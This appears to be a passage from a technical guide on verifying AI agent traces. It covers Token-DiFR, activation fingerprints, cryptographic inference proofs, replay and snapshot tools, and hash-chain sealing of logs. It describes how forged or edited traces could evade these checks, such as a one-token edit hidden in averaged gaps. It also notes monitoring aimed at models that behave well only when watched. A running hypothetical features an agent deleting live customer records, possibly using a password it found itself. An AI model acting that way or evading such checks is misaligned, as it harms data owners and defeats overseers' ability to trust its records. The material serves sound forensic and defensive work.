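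Token-DiFR, a method from November 2025, measures the size of each mismatch. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed it in *DiFR* to check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises, without faults. They mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks, in which the server repeatedly skipped the most likely tokens and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. An investigator could also use Token-DiFR on a disputed trace, although the researchers didn't test it that way.

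### How the check works

Some servers sample by adding seeded random numbers to the tokens' scores. If the provider and the verifier (whoever does the check) share the seed, they add the same numbers, so any difference between the tokens they choose must come from the scores.

1. The verifier loads a trusted copy of the model, with the settings named in the trace.
2. It runs the prompt and the whole recorded reply through the model in one pass. This gives the scores at every position at once, and often handles tokens three to five times as fast as writing them one by one.
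3. At each position, it adds the seeded noise to the scores and finds the token with the highest total.
4. It measures how far the claimed token's total falls short of that.

The shortfall, or gap, is:

gap = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T·g꜀)

Here ℓ is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature. The letter v marks the verifier's choice and c the claimed token. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is 0. Suppose that at temperature 1 there are three candidates:

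| Token | Score | Noise | Total | Gap if the trace claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.10 | 5.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 4.9 | 0.25 | 5.15 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 3.75 |

The verifier picks token B. If the trace has A instead, a tiny rounding difference could explain it, but if it has C, the original server's scores must have been very different from the verifier's, which is suspicious. The verifier always works from the recorded text, so a mismatch at one token doesn't carry over to the next.

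Many servers also discard unlikely candidates before the draw. If the verifier's copy would have discarded the claimed token, the gap is infinite, so the method uses a fixed maximum instead. The verifier then averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest.

### What the tests found

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. For each model, they generated about a million tokens in each of nine setups. Some setups were honest but used different chips or software, and others had a deliberate fault.

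The Token-DiFR paper reports that over 98% of tokens match between provider and verifier, though its detailed results for honest setups range from 95% to nearly 100%. The match rate is less informative than it sounds, because 76% to 85% of tokens matched even with the wrong seed. Most tokens are so predictable that the noise seldom changes them. The size of the gaps separated the cases much better, averaging 0.27 to 0.51 with the wrong seed, depending on the model, and at most 0.06 in honest runs.

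The researchers score detection by AUC, the probability that a faulty batch of tokens looks worse than an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check:

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
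| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.9776 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Stored context compressed to 8 bits | 0.8317 | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

The headline result is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit compression within 300 tokens. It should be read with some care when a false alarm would mean accusing someone of forgery. When the researchers allowed false alarms in at most 1% of honest batches, the AUC at 300 tokens fell to 0.977, though it still reached 1 at 1,000 tokens.

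The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest baseline included different types of chip, and the ordinary variation between them hid the effect. When the verifier used the same chips, software and arrangement as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

The batches also consisted of tokens drawn at random from many replies. The tokens in a single disputed reply all follow from the same prompt, and their errors may be related, so 300 of them are probably weaker evidence than 300 tokens in these tests.

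### Could an accuser fool it?

None of the tests involved an invented trace. The closest test used text from the right model with the wrong seed, which Token-DiFR detected almost perfectly within 100 tokens. Text from a different model or a person should usually stand out more, because its token choices would reflect different scores as well as different noise.

An accuser who can choose the seed might search for one that makes the model produce the invented text. This is impractical for a long reply. The tokens that Qwen3-30B-A3B chose had an average log-probability of −0.27, so an ordinary 200-token reply has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁴. The accuser would have to try roughly 3 × 10²³ seeds, and more for text that the model is less likely to produce. A 20-token command would take only about 200 seeds. But the model does produce the command with the seed the accuser finds, so the trace is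 a selected run rather than a forgery.

A more promising trick is to change a single token and let the model continue from there with the original seed. Changing one word in a deletion command, for example, might make it remove everything instead of just duplicates. Every later token would match, leaving one large gap. If that gap were 3.75, an average over 200 tokens would miss the edit. The average would rise by about 0.02, which is no more than the average gap in honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B that the researchers generated on one type of chip and checked on another.

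The verifier would have to look at the tokens one by one. In those honest runs, about two tokens in 1,000 had a gap above 3.75 or were ones the verifier would have discarded. If such tokens occur independently, about a third of genuine 200-token replies would contain at least one. With identical chips and setup, the rate was about one in 10,000, and about 2% of such replies would contain one. The chance that an honest run would produce such a token at the disputed word is 0.2%, or 0.01% with identical chips and setup, provided that the verifier picked out the word before looking at the gaps.

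### Who holds the weights and the seed

A developer has easier ways to make a genuine trace fail, such as giving the verifier the wrong seed or a slightly different version of the weights. Large gaps can also have innocent causes. But a long text with tiny gaps is very hard to explain unless the model wrote it, so a passing result is stronger evidence than a failing one.

Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public, using about 500,000 tokens per company at temperature 0, where no seed is needed. Three of the five differed noticeably from the reference copy. Two of those three wrapped users' prompts in an older standard format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. In a dispute, a missing system prompt could likewise make a genuine trace look forged.

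Outsiders can do all this only with open-weight models. For a closed model, the developer has to run the check or let in someone both sides trust. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) apply the same check inside a company to catch anyone smuggling out a model's weights in its replies. The company has to trust, among other things, that the verification server is honest and that the log of every input, output and seed is tamper-evident. The replies to be checked must also be chosen randomly and in secret, so that a cheat can't behave well only when watched.

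The log matters most when a trace is disputed. If the developer recorded the seed when the agent ran, in a log it can't alter, it can't substitute another seed after an accusation. A log that only the developer controls offers little protection unless signatures or attested hardware make changes detectable.

If the developer refuses to reveal the seed, the verifier can still measure how probable the model finds each token. This test needs five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, and a cheat can fool it. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of compressed models until their text looked as probable, on average, as text from the genuine ones. The simpler test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. Without the seed, a disputed trace will also pass if the model could plausibly have written it, even if it didn't.

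### What an activation fingerprint shows

Other methods compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The provider saves a compressed sample of them, called a fingerprint, while the model writes. The verifier later runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. It stores their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens instead of 262 kilobytes for the full set of activations.

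Across various chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 values in an honest fingerprint differed in magnitude from the verifier's. At least 125 differed when the verifier used a different model. When the prompt included a short hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer, at least 67 differed, well above the limit of 38. In the database case, if the evaluator had deleted a line telling the agent to remove inactive customers, a fingerprint from the original run might not match the edited trace. Ong and colleagues caution that small changes in wording are harder to catch.

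Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the thousands of activations at a token by a shared random matrix to get a much shorter list, or fingerprint, and measures the distance between the provider's fingerprint and the verifier's. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Neither method needs the seed, but both require the provider to modify its serving software to save the fingerprints.

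A fingerprint depends only on the text and the model, so it can't show who wrote the text. Suppose an accuser types "I will now delete every customer record" as the agent's reply and runs it through an open-weight model. The resulting activations will match the verifier's just as well as those from a genuine reply. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of reconstructability. It shows that the model produces these activations when it reads the text, but not that the model chose the words. In their tests, with false alarms limited to 1%, Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at spotting text sampled with the wrong seed. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could generate the text with a cheap model and use the expensive one only to make the fingerprints.

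How much a fingerprint proves in a dispute therefore depends on who made it and when. One that an accuser supplies for an open-weight model proves almost nothing. But if the developer delivered one with the original reply, the developer would have committed itself to that text and could not easily disown it later.

### Testing the service instead of the trace

Some tests send prompts to a service and compare the replies with those of a trusted copy, which requires no weights, seed or fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues describe two such tests. Model equality testing compares whole sets of replies, character by character or token by token. The rank-based uniformity test ranks each reply from the service among about 100 from a local copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. This test could not reliably detect compression to 8 bits.

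*One Token Is Enough* (2026) examines the distribution of a model's single-token answers, using at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. The method needs a trusted reference, such as the original developer's own service, so it is better suited to checking a reseller than to checking that developer. A provider might also recognise published test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

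These tests check which model a service is running now. A second team can use them to help confirm that its reruns used the intended model, but they cannot show which model produced an earlier trace.

### Mathematical proofs

A provider can also produce a cryptographic proof that a particular model computed a particular output. Anyone can check the proof without the weights if the provider has published a commitment to them. A commitment is a short code that ties the provider to specific weights without revealing them. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights either.

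Such proofs long had a reputation for being hopelessly slow. Ong and colleagues multiplied the time an earlier system, zkLLM, took for one computation by 2,000, and estimated that it would need about 23 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. That estimate seems to have been far too high even then. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a newer system as 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, which is possible only if one zkLLM computation covered about 2,000 tokens rather than one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that it took 388 seconds to make a proof and about two seconds to check it.

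Sable proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, which costs about 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof covers every token of the reply, including the random choices that follow from the seed, so it shows what a fingerprint cannot. It has three drawbacks for settling disputes:

- It applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's top choice agrees with the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions. A company would have to serve the whole-number version from the start, because Sable can't prove what an ordinary server wrote.
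- It isn't zero-knowledge. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends it for open-weight models.
- Each proof of that length takes up about 135 megabytes.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Solberg, it normally proves only one token at a time and doesn't check random sampling. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its cost at 71 to 93 times that of reading the same text on an ordinary server.

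Song proposes checking random samples of the computation on an ordinary server, without the whole-number version. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be good enough to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but it would not protect a single deletion command from being replaced. Stricter settings are possible but take more computation.

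| Method | What the verifier needs | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | weights, prompt and seed | the model chose this text, apart from small differences |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | weights, prompt and fingerprint | the model gives these activations for this text |
| Tests of a service | fresh replies and a trusted reference | the service now behaves like the reference |
| Sable | a commitment to the weights, and the proof | a whole-number version of the model wrote this text |

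For a dispute over an open-weight model on an ordinary server, Token-DiFR is the most useful of these, because it tests the model's choice of tokens and needs only the seed from the server. It has not yet been shown to work on agents. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on chat replies of at most 512 tokens, while an agent's trace can run to millions. They also didn't test it with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a server by having a smaller model draft the tokens.

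### Genuine replies to false tool results

Like an exact repeat, Token-DiFR takes the recorded prompt as given, so a genuine reply to an invented tool result will pass. Song's system has the same gap, as it explicitly doesn't guarantee that tool results are true.

Changing a tool result after the run is harder to hide. The model wrote its later replies in response to the original result, so they may fit the altered one badly and show large gaps. A check like this might have helped with the falsified traces in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had the weights but would also have needed the seeds. Even then, the check might have missed a small change that had little effect on what the agent wrote next.

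Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *VET Your Agent* that whoever hosts an agent can alter its inputs, invent its outputs or show only some of them. They report that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Their main remedy is the web proof, in which a notary helps certify that a reply came over an encrypted connection from a particular website. It works for both tools and closed models, and usually takes less than three times as long as an ordinary request.

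For a closed model, a web proof avoids the need for weights and seeds because it shows that the text came from the developer's own service. It doesn't show which model that service ran, and Grigor and colleagues assume that the services are honest. In the earlier example, the evaluator ran the customer database on its own machine, so a web proof would only confirm that the evaluator had supplied the database's reply.

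## Recording a run and playing it back: tool stubs, snapshots and replay fidelity

Token-DiFR and web proofs test where the text in a trace came from, but not whether the harness passed the model's delete command on correctly or what that command does to the database. An investigator can check both by replaying the run, if someone recorded enough of it.

### What to keep

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report leaves out personal and confidential data, while the retained records are as complete as possible. For run 17 of the database example, their lists come to roughly this:

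| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | a redacted trace | every prompt, reply and piece of reasoning, plus the harness's own inputs and outputs, with timestamps |
| System | the exact model version, temperature and seed | training documents, change logs, and a way to use the same model version again |
| Tools | the database software, its version, what it lets an agent do, and its instructions | each query and reply, any errors, how the agent got its login, and the database's state before, during and after |

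The harness's inputs and outputs would reveal a cut-off command, and the login history would show whether the evaluator gave the agent permission to delete records or the agent found a password by itself.

Ezell and colleagues wrote these lists for companies that build or run agents. In the database example, the evaluator ran the harness and the database, so the evaluator has to keep most of the items listed. The developer holds the change logs and the old model version. AI companies agree to store nothing for some customers, and in those cases there may be no log to request.

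The record also has to contain the tool results themselves. A recorder can save space by keeping only a digest of each result (a short code computed from its contents), but a replay can't return a result from its digest, according to the manual for the recorder *NovaFabric* (2026).

### Recording the traffic

Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, describes agrepl, an open-source tool that records an agent from the outside.

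1. The user starts the agent through agrepl, which puts a proxy between the agent and the internet. The agent's machine trusts the proxy's security certificate, so the proxy can read encrypted traffic.
2. agrepl saves each request to a model or an online tool, together with the answer.
3. For a replay, agrepl runs the original command again and blocks all outside connections.
4. When the program sends a request, agrepl computes a key from it, looks for a recorded request with the same key, and returns the saved answer.

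The developer doesn't have to change the agent's code, because agrepl only needs access to the network traffic. But some of what an agent does never crosses a network. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) lists local document searches, tools that run inside the agent's own program, and reads from memory as examples. If the customer database were a file on the agent's machine, agrepl would record the model's reply containing the delete command but not the database's response. A replay could then repeat the deletion on whatever file was there, so an investigator should run it on a copy.

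Many requests carry a date or identification number that changes every time, so a key that includes these will never match, while a key that leaves out too much will treat different requests as the same. agrepl's web page, *Debug AI agents with deterministic replay*, suggests using replays to test changes to a prompt. But if the key includes the prompt's wording, a changed prompt has no recorded answer, and if the key omits it, the program receives the model's answer to the old prompt.

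### What a fidelity of 1.0 measures

Mudasiru tested agrepl with 250 replays across five workloads and reports a replay fidelity of 1.0, the highest possible score for how closely a replay reproduces the steps and states of the recorded run. The median time per step fell by 98.3% because looking up an answer is much faster than waiting for a model to write one.

No model generated anything in those 250 replays. According to the project's description of agrepl, "Replay is a lookup, not a re-execution." The score therefore shows that the surrounding program behaved the same way when it received the same answers. That is useful to know because a program that reads the clock or picks a random number can send different requests the second time. But the test covered only five workloads, so it is weak evidence about other programs.

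A perfect replay of run 17 would likewise test only the harness, not whether the model would write the delete command again. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) makes the same distinction about ActiveGraph, a system that rebuilds runs from a log. The paper promises that replaying an existing log gives the same result every time, but not that running the agent again would give that result.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) shows by experiment how much these two things can differ. Gonuguntla replayed the commands from recorded runs of a coding agent in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment), stopping 30% or 70% of the way through. The same model then received the recorded history up to that point and continued at temperature 0.

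In Gonuguntla's check, 707 of 708 environments matched the original, but the models often acted differently. After an early restart, a small Qwen model departed from its recorded commands at some point in 95.5% of cases, and a larger one in 53.3%. The first command after the restart differed in 35% of cases for the small model and 6% for the larger one. Both were compressed models that solved few of the tasks, so these rates don't apply to today's leading agents.

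### When the agent asks something new

Suppose the developer wants to rerun the agent but no longer has access to the database. The developer could use tool stubs, stand-ins that return the results recorded in run 17. In that run, the agent searched for customers with an empty "last login" field. On the rerun, it searches for customers with open orders. The recording contains no result for that search, although the result might have stopped the agent from deleting anything.

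*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) sets out a protocol for repeating the work of financial agents, and requires a rule for such unmatched questions. In this protocol, "replay" means a fresh run of the agent, and the tools can be either live or frozen. If the agent calls live tools again, a different result may come from the agent or from changed data, whereas with frozen tools the difference has to come from the agent.

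Khatchadourian's own data show how often an agent's tool calls change between trials. In a task that involved handling faulty financial records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, about a negative trade price, the agent decided to quarantine the record in all three trials. In the first trial, it looked up earlier fixes twice and then alerted a human, whereas in the other two it looked them up three times and alerted nobody. Stubs recorded from the first trial might have had no response to return for the third lookup.

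The 84% may be too high, because the program recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's reply. The 26% may also overstate how often the agent repeated itself, since it compares only the names of the tools and not the inputs the agent gave them. A reader can't check either point in the logs, because the program rewrote them with blank tool results when decisions differed between trials, and those were the cases that most needed explaining.

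There are three ways to handle a question with no recorded answer.

SymTrace, a system described in *Repair or Resample* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), ends a replay as soon as a request fails to match the record. ActiveGraph does the same in its strict mode, while its permissive mode sends the new request to a live model. Stopping prevents a false answer from misleading the agent, but it can bias a failure rate, because the reruns that finish will be the ones that make the same requests as run 17, and those are probably also the most likely to end in a deletion.

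A program can **simulate** the tool by making up a plausible answer. *Opaque Service Virtualisation* (2016) describes matching an unfamiliar request to the closest recorded type of request. This is risky for a customer database, because the closest match to a question about one customer may be the record of another. A language model can also simulate the tool, but *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) warns that a simulator that drifts during a run can mislead an agent. If a simulated database wrongly reports that a customer has no orders, and the agent then deletes that customer, the fault is in the simulator.

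The investigator can restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the real database, before each attempt so that one run's deletions don't affect the next. The restored database can return results for any query, including those the agent didn't make in run 17.

The evaluator started all 40 runs from one copy of the database, so a snapshot is the best choice here. Stopping the run makes sense for an outside service that nobody can copy, as long as the investigator reports how many runs stopped. Simulated answers are useful for finding possible failures, but they are poor evidence of how often a failure happens with the real tool.

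### What a snapshot can miss

For coding agents, there is a strict test of whether a recorded run can be reproduced. It has two criteria:

- Starting from the recorded version of the code, the agent's edits produce exactly the files that it left behind.
- The agent's shell commands, run again in the same folder, print exactly the same output, byte for byte.

If replaying the edits doesn't produce the final files, somebody may have changed the files or the trace afterwards. If the commands print different output, the run depended on something missing from the trace, such as an installed package or a web page.

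Few long runs would pass the second criterion, because many commands print the time or a temporary file name. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, therefore masked such values before comparing. They re-executed the commands from 94 recorded runs in fresh containers and compared the output and the changed files after every step. Only 70 of the runs matched at every step. They replaced some of the runs that did not match with others, but an investigator checking a claim about a specific run cannot use a different one.

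Gonuguntla's 707 matches out of 708 look much better, but that check compared only the codes that show whether a command succeeded, and a search that finds the wrong files can still succeed. Gonuguntla also replayed only part of each run, which gave the copies less time to diverge.

The choice of what to compare can change the result even when the replays are the same. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a test environment that imitates phone, music and payment apps. They first used the settings declared for the original runs, including the seed. Then they repeated the replays but reset the random number generator before every step. This table gives the number of runs that matched the original, out of 71:

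| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and the grader's verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and the verdict | 66 | 70 |
| The verdict alone | 70 | 70 |

With the declared settings, the replay success rate was therefore 59% or 99%, depending on what Liu and Lu compared. Most mismatches in printed output came from the expiry times of login tokens, the temporary codes that keep a user signed in. In four runs, however, the databases contained different data even though the output and verdict matched. For run 17, a matching verdict of "deleted live records" would not be enough, because the replay might have deleted different customers' records.

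Accounts can hold state that none of these checks cover. In one AppWorld run, both replays matched the original on all three measures. Liu and Lu then logged each replay out and tried an earlier login token. One replay accepted the token and added a playlist, while the other refused it. The replay that accepted it had created a new token at each of 20 logins. The other had received the same token every time, so logging out cancelled the only one it had.

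Recording the seed, as Ezell and colleagues recommend, doesn't fully solve the problem of randomness, because a program halfway through a run has already used part of the random sequence the seed produces. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment whose tools fail at random, with a fixed script in place of the model. They saved 24 states partway through and restored five copies of each with the original seed.

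The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because each copy restarted the random sequence from the beginning. Once the snapshot also saved the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched. An investigator who only compared the replays with each other, or only checked the final score, which never changed, would have missed the error.

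Clocks cause similar trouble. If the agent deletes accounts that have been inactive for two years, a replay six months later may delete more of them unless the investigator sets the clock back. A container doesn't normally include its own clock, so the investigator has to set the time separately.

An investigator can't take a snapshot of someone else's website or a live bank account. They can save the pages the agent saw, but a saved page can't respond to a new search. *Proof of Execution* (2026) excludes such things from what a replay can cover unless somebody captured them at the time. It also stresses that a faithful replay is consistent with the recorded conditions but doesn't show what the outside world is like now. For actions that reach other people, such as sending an email, the investigator needs a stub or a test account so that the replay doesn't repeat them.

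### What benchmark papers release

Even well-known benchmarks often don't publish enough to rebuild the environment. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that none of eight agent benchmark papers identified the exact software image, though seven described the harness and its tools to some extent. Several named the image by a tag, a label that its owner can later attach to different software. A digest would identify the exact contents. The code repository for MLE-bench, a test of machine learning engineering, gives instructions for building the image, but two people who follow them can end up with different images.

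Only two of the eight, WebArena and AgentBench, got full marks for disclosing the model settings. Only AgentBench gave full counts of the different ways agents failed. Four older benchmarks that don't involve agents averaged 0.66 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the agent benchmarks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They wrote patches of about 30 lines each that make two common harnesses save these details automatically.

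Their scoring is meant to show whether a reader could attempt a faithful rerun. It has no category for traces, so a paper could score a perfect 1 without publishing any. Nobody could then replay a disputed run from that paper, however well it described the setup.

### Changing one step

A replay is more useful for testing explanations when the investigator changes something partway through. The shutdown tests changed the instructions before the agent started, so the whole run could vary. With a recording, an investigator can keep the run the same up to a chosen step, make one change there, and let the agent continue.

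*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that lets an investigator change a run at a chosen step. The investigator can have the model choose again, force it to take a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the earlier conversation, or switch to another model. The agent then continues from that point many times, because a single continuation could turn out differently by chance.

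Suppose an investigator tries this on run 17, having the model choose again at three different steps, with 50 continuations from each:

| Step chosen again | What the agent originally did there | Continuations with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | listed the database's tables | 4 of 50 |
| 5 | decided that an empty "last login" field meant a dead account | 6 of 50 |
| 6 | sent the delete command | 50 of 50 |

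Shah's rule is to pick the last step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome, which here is step 5. By step 6 the agent had already settled on deleting the records. Choosing again at step 2, where the agent listed the tables, prevents the most deletions, but it also leads to a new choice at step 5. To test the explanation more directly, the investigator could fill in the "last login" fields in the recorded tool result and see whether the deletions stop.

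This rule can mislead when a failure needs two mistakes, so Causal Agent Replay can also divide responsibility between steps by trying many combinations of them. In an artificial run where Shah planted two equal causes, the tool scored them 0.44 and 0.45, and scored an irrelevant third step close to zero. Shah tested these methods only on artificial runs and used mock tools in the demonstrations.

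Results like those in the table mean little unless the restored run behaves like the original when nobody changes anything. Shah proposes reporting an action-match rate, the share of recorded actions that the model repeats in a replay. A low rate could mean that the provider has updated the model or that the snapshot is missing something. It could also reflect random sampling, so a verifier needs to compare the rate with the agent's ordinary variation. Shah gives no figure for the action-match rate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found no measured match with the original reported for any of the other methods they reviewed for changing a run partway through.

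Without that comparison, an investigator can easily mistake chance for the effect of a change. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failures by teams of agents. When they reran the whole task, the same failure came back in 68% of attempts. When SymTrace replayed the recorded steps up to a chosen point and then let the agents continue, the failure came back in 81%. It disappeared in the other 19% although nobody had fixed anything, so if a developer changes one step and the failure disappears in 19% of continuations, the change may have done nothing.

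The investigator can also keep the model's replies fixed and change a tool. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) did this with six small recorded incidents, including the deletion of a production file. When the tool's replies also came from the record, the test gave the same result whether or not the developer had added a safeguard, because the tool never ran. When the tool ran live on the recorded request, the test distinguished the safe version from the unsafe one in all six incidents. So a developer who says that a new safeguard would have prevented run 17 should run it against the recorded delete command, on a copy of the database. That would not show that the safeguard stops a differently worded command.

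Restarting a run from many points takes a lot of computation, but it can correct what people and models conclude from reading the trace. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed coding runs. They then restarted the agent just before and just after the marked steps to see how often it succeeded. At 64 of the 95 steps they tested, the chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers identified the step where it fell most. The marked steps may still have been mistakes, since an agent can recover from one, but most of them didn't cause the run to fail. The experiment took an average of 331 continuations per run.

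## Sealing the record: hashes, signatures and outside timestamps

A replay won't expose consistent edits to a trace. Suppose run 17 of the database example was harmless, and the evaluator changed its log a month later to make it look like a failure. To detect this, an outsider needs evidence of what the log contained when the run ended.

NovaFabric, an open-source recorder developed by Mohsen Seyedkazemi Ardebili, produces such evidence by sealing the record of a run, using several older techniques together.

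### A log with three entries

A hash function turns any data into a short code called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. To illustrate how a log uses a hash function, a toy version could multiply the previous entry's hash by 31, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits.

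Suppose the agent found 60 accounts with an empty "last login" field, deleted the 57 that were actually inactive, and encountered no errors. The evaluator later changes 57 to 60 in the log, so it falsely shows the agent deleting three active customers' accounts.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Found 60 accounts | 060 | 060 |
| 2. Deleted 57 rows (changed to 60) | 917 | 920 |
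| 3. Met 0 errors | 427 | 520 |

The original hash of entry 2 is 917, the last three digits of 60 × 31 + 57 = 1,917. If the evaluator changes only the text of the entry, it no longer matches that hash. If the evaluator also changes the hash to 920 to match the new text, entry 3 stops matching, because its hash of 427 was calculated from 917. A log built this way is called a hash chain. The last hash, here 427, depends on every entry, so anyone who has kept it can detect a change anywhere in the log.

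But the evaluator controls the whole log and can replace 427 with 520 as well. The edited log is then consistent, and an outsider who never saw 427 can't tell it was changed.

### Putting the last hash out of reach

A digital signature stops anyone but the evaluator from rebuilding the log undetected. The evaluator signs the last hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who edits the log can't sign the new hash without the private key, but the evaluator can still edit the log and sign it again.

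An outside timestamp also restricts the evaluator. The evaluator sends the hash to a timestamp authority, a separate organisation that signs the hash together with the current time. The authority never sees the log. If the evaluator got a timestamp for 427 on the day of the run, any timestamp it gets for 520 a month later will show the later date. However, it could have prepared both versions on the first day, had both timestamped, and published the one it preferred.

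A public append-only log exposes that trick if outsiders accept only hashes that appear in it, because anyone could then see both versions. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026) describes the two proofs such a log provides. One shows that a particular hash is in the log, and the other shows that today's log extends an earlier one without changing it. The log combines hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single hash remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, keeps the proofs small, at about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

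The operator of a public log could still show one history to the evaluator and another to the developer. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing each new state of the log, so that outsiders reject any version without their signatures. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust an organisation that runs its own log.

### What NovaFabric seals

NovaFabric stores each run as a folder of ordinary files, called a Run Capsule. According to the October manual for *NovaFabric*, the folder contains:

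- the requests to the model and its replies
- the tool calls and a description of the software environment
- a record of any passwords or other secrets that the recorder found and removed
- a list of gaps, such as events the recorder dropped because it was overloaded
- a manifest with a hash of every evidence file

Sealing is optional. It signs the manifest, enters it in an append-only log and can add an outside timestamp. If someone then edits a tool result, the file no longer matches its hash in the manifest. If they also update the manifest to match, the signature check fails. In the September evaluation of *NovaFabric*, the verification command rejected all three kinds of tampering tested.

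An outsider can run the same command. It reports whether the signature, timestamp and log entry are valid, and separately whether there is any reason to trust the signer's identity and the time. Anyone can create a key, or set up a timestamp authority that will sign any date, so a capsule can be intact without proving who made it or when. In strict mode, the command rejects such a capsule.

NovaFabric's own log is weaker than a public one. By default it is a local database, and the proof inside a capsule refers to a log state that nobody has signed or witnessed. NovaFabric offers witnesses as an experimental feature.

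NovaFabric exports a signed package for auditors called an Evidence Bundle. Each bundle has a label showing whether it could be authenticated in a legal dispute without a witness. The signing key comes inside the package, so an outsider has to learn from another source which key to expect. The checking software can also be wrong, and an earlier version of NovaFabric's server reported tampered bundles as valid. The developer designed the bundles so that standard tools can check them without NovaFabric, but as of September no independent verifier had tried.

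### Five modes, two of which run anything

NovaFabric uses "replay" for five different operations:

| Mode | Does the program run? | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | no | a read-only view of the recorded run |
| Semantic | no | a score for how similar replies are in wording |
| Exact | no | a report on whether the run qualifies for exact repetition |
| Mocked | yes, with recorded model replies and some recorded tool results | an error if anything differs from the record |
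| Intervention | yes, with a recorded reply changed | the program's behaviour after a changed model reply |

Passing "exact" replay shows only that the recording includes a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call. The September paper, however, described this mode as running the agent again, so a report also needs to name the NovaFabric version.

Mocked mode tests the harness. In the September evaluation, it made no live model calls in any of the ten scenarios, but only two finished, because the tool didn't supply recorded tool results. The October version supplies them for some kinds of tools, but the developer has not yet repeated the evaluation.

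Intervention mode can't test whether the agent would have spared the live customers if their "last login" fields had been filled in, because a changed tool result appears in the new capsule but never reaches the running program.

### What a seal cannot show

A seal protects whatever the recorder wrote, including anything false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* with aider, a harness for coding agents. They added a hash chain to aider's record and made aider falsify that record in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

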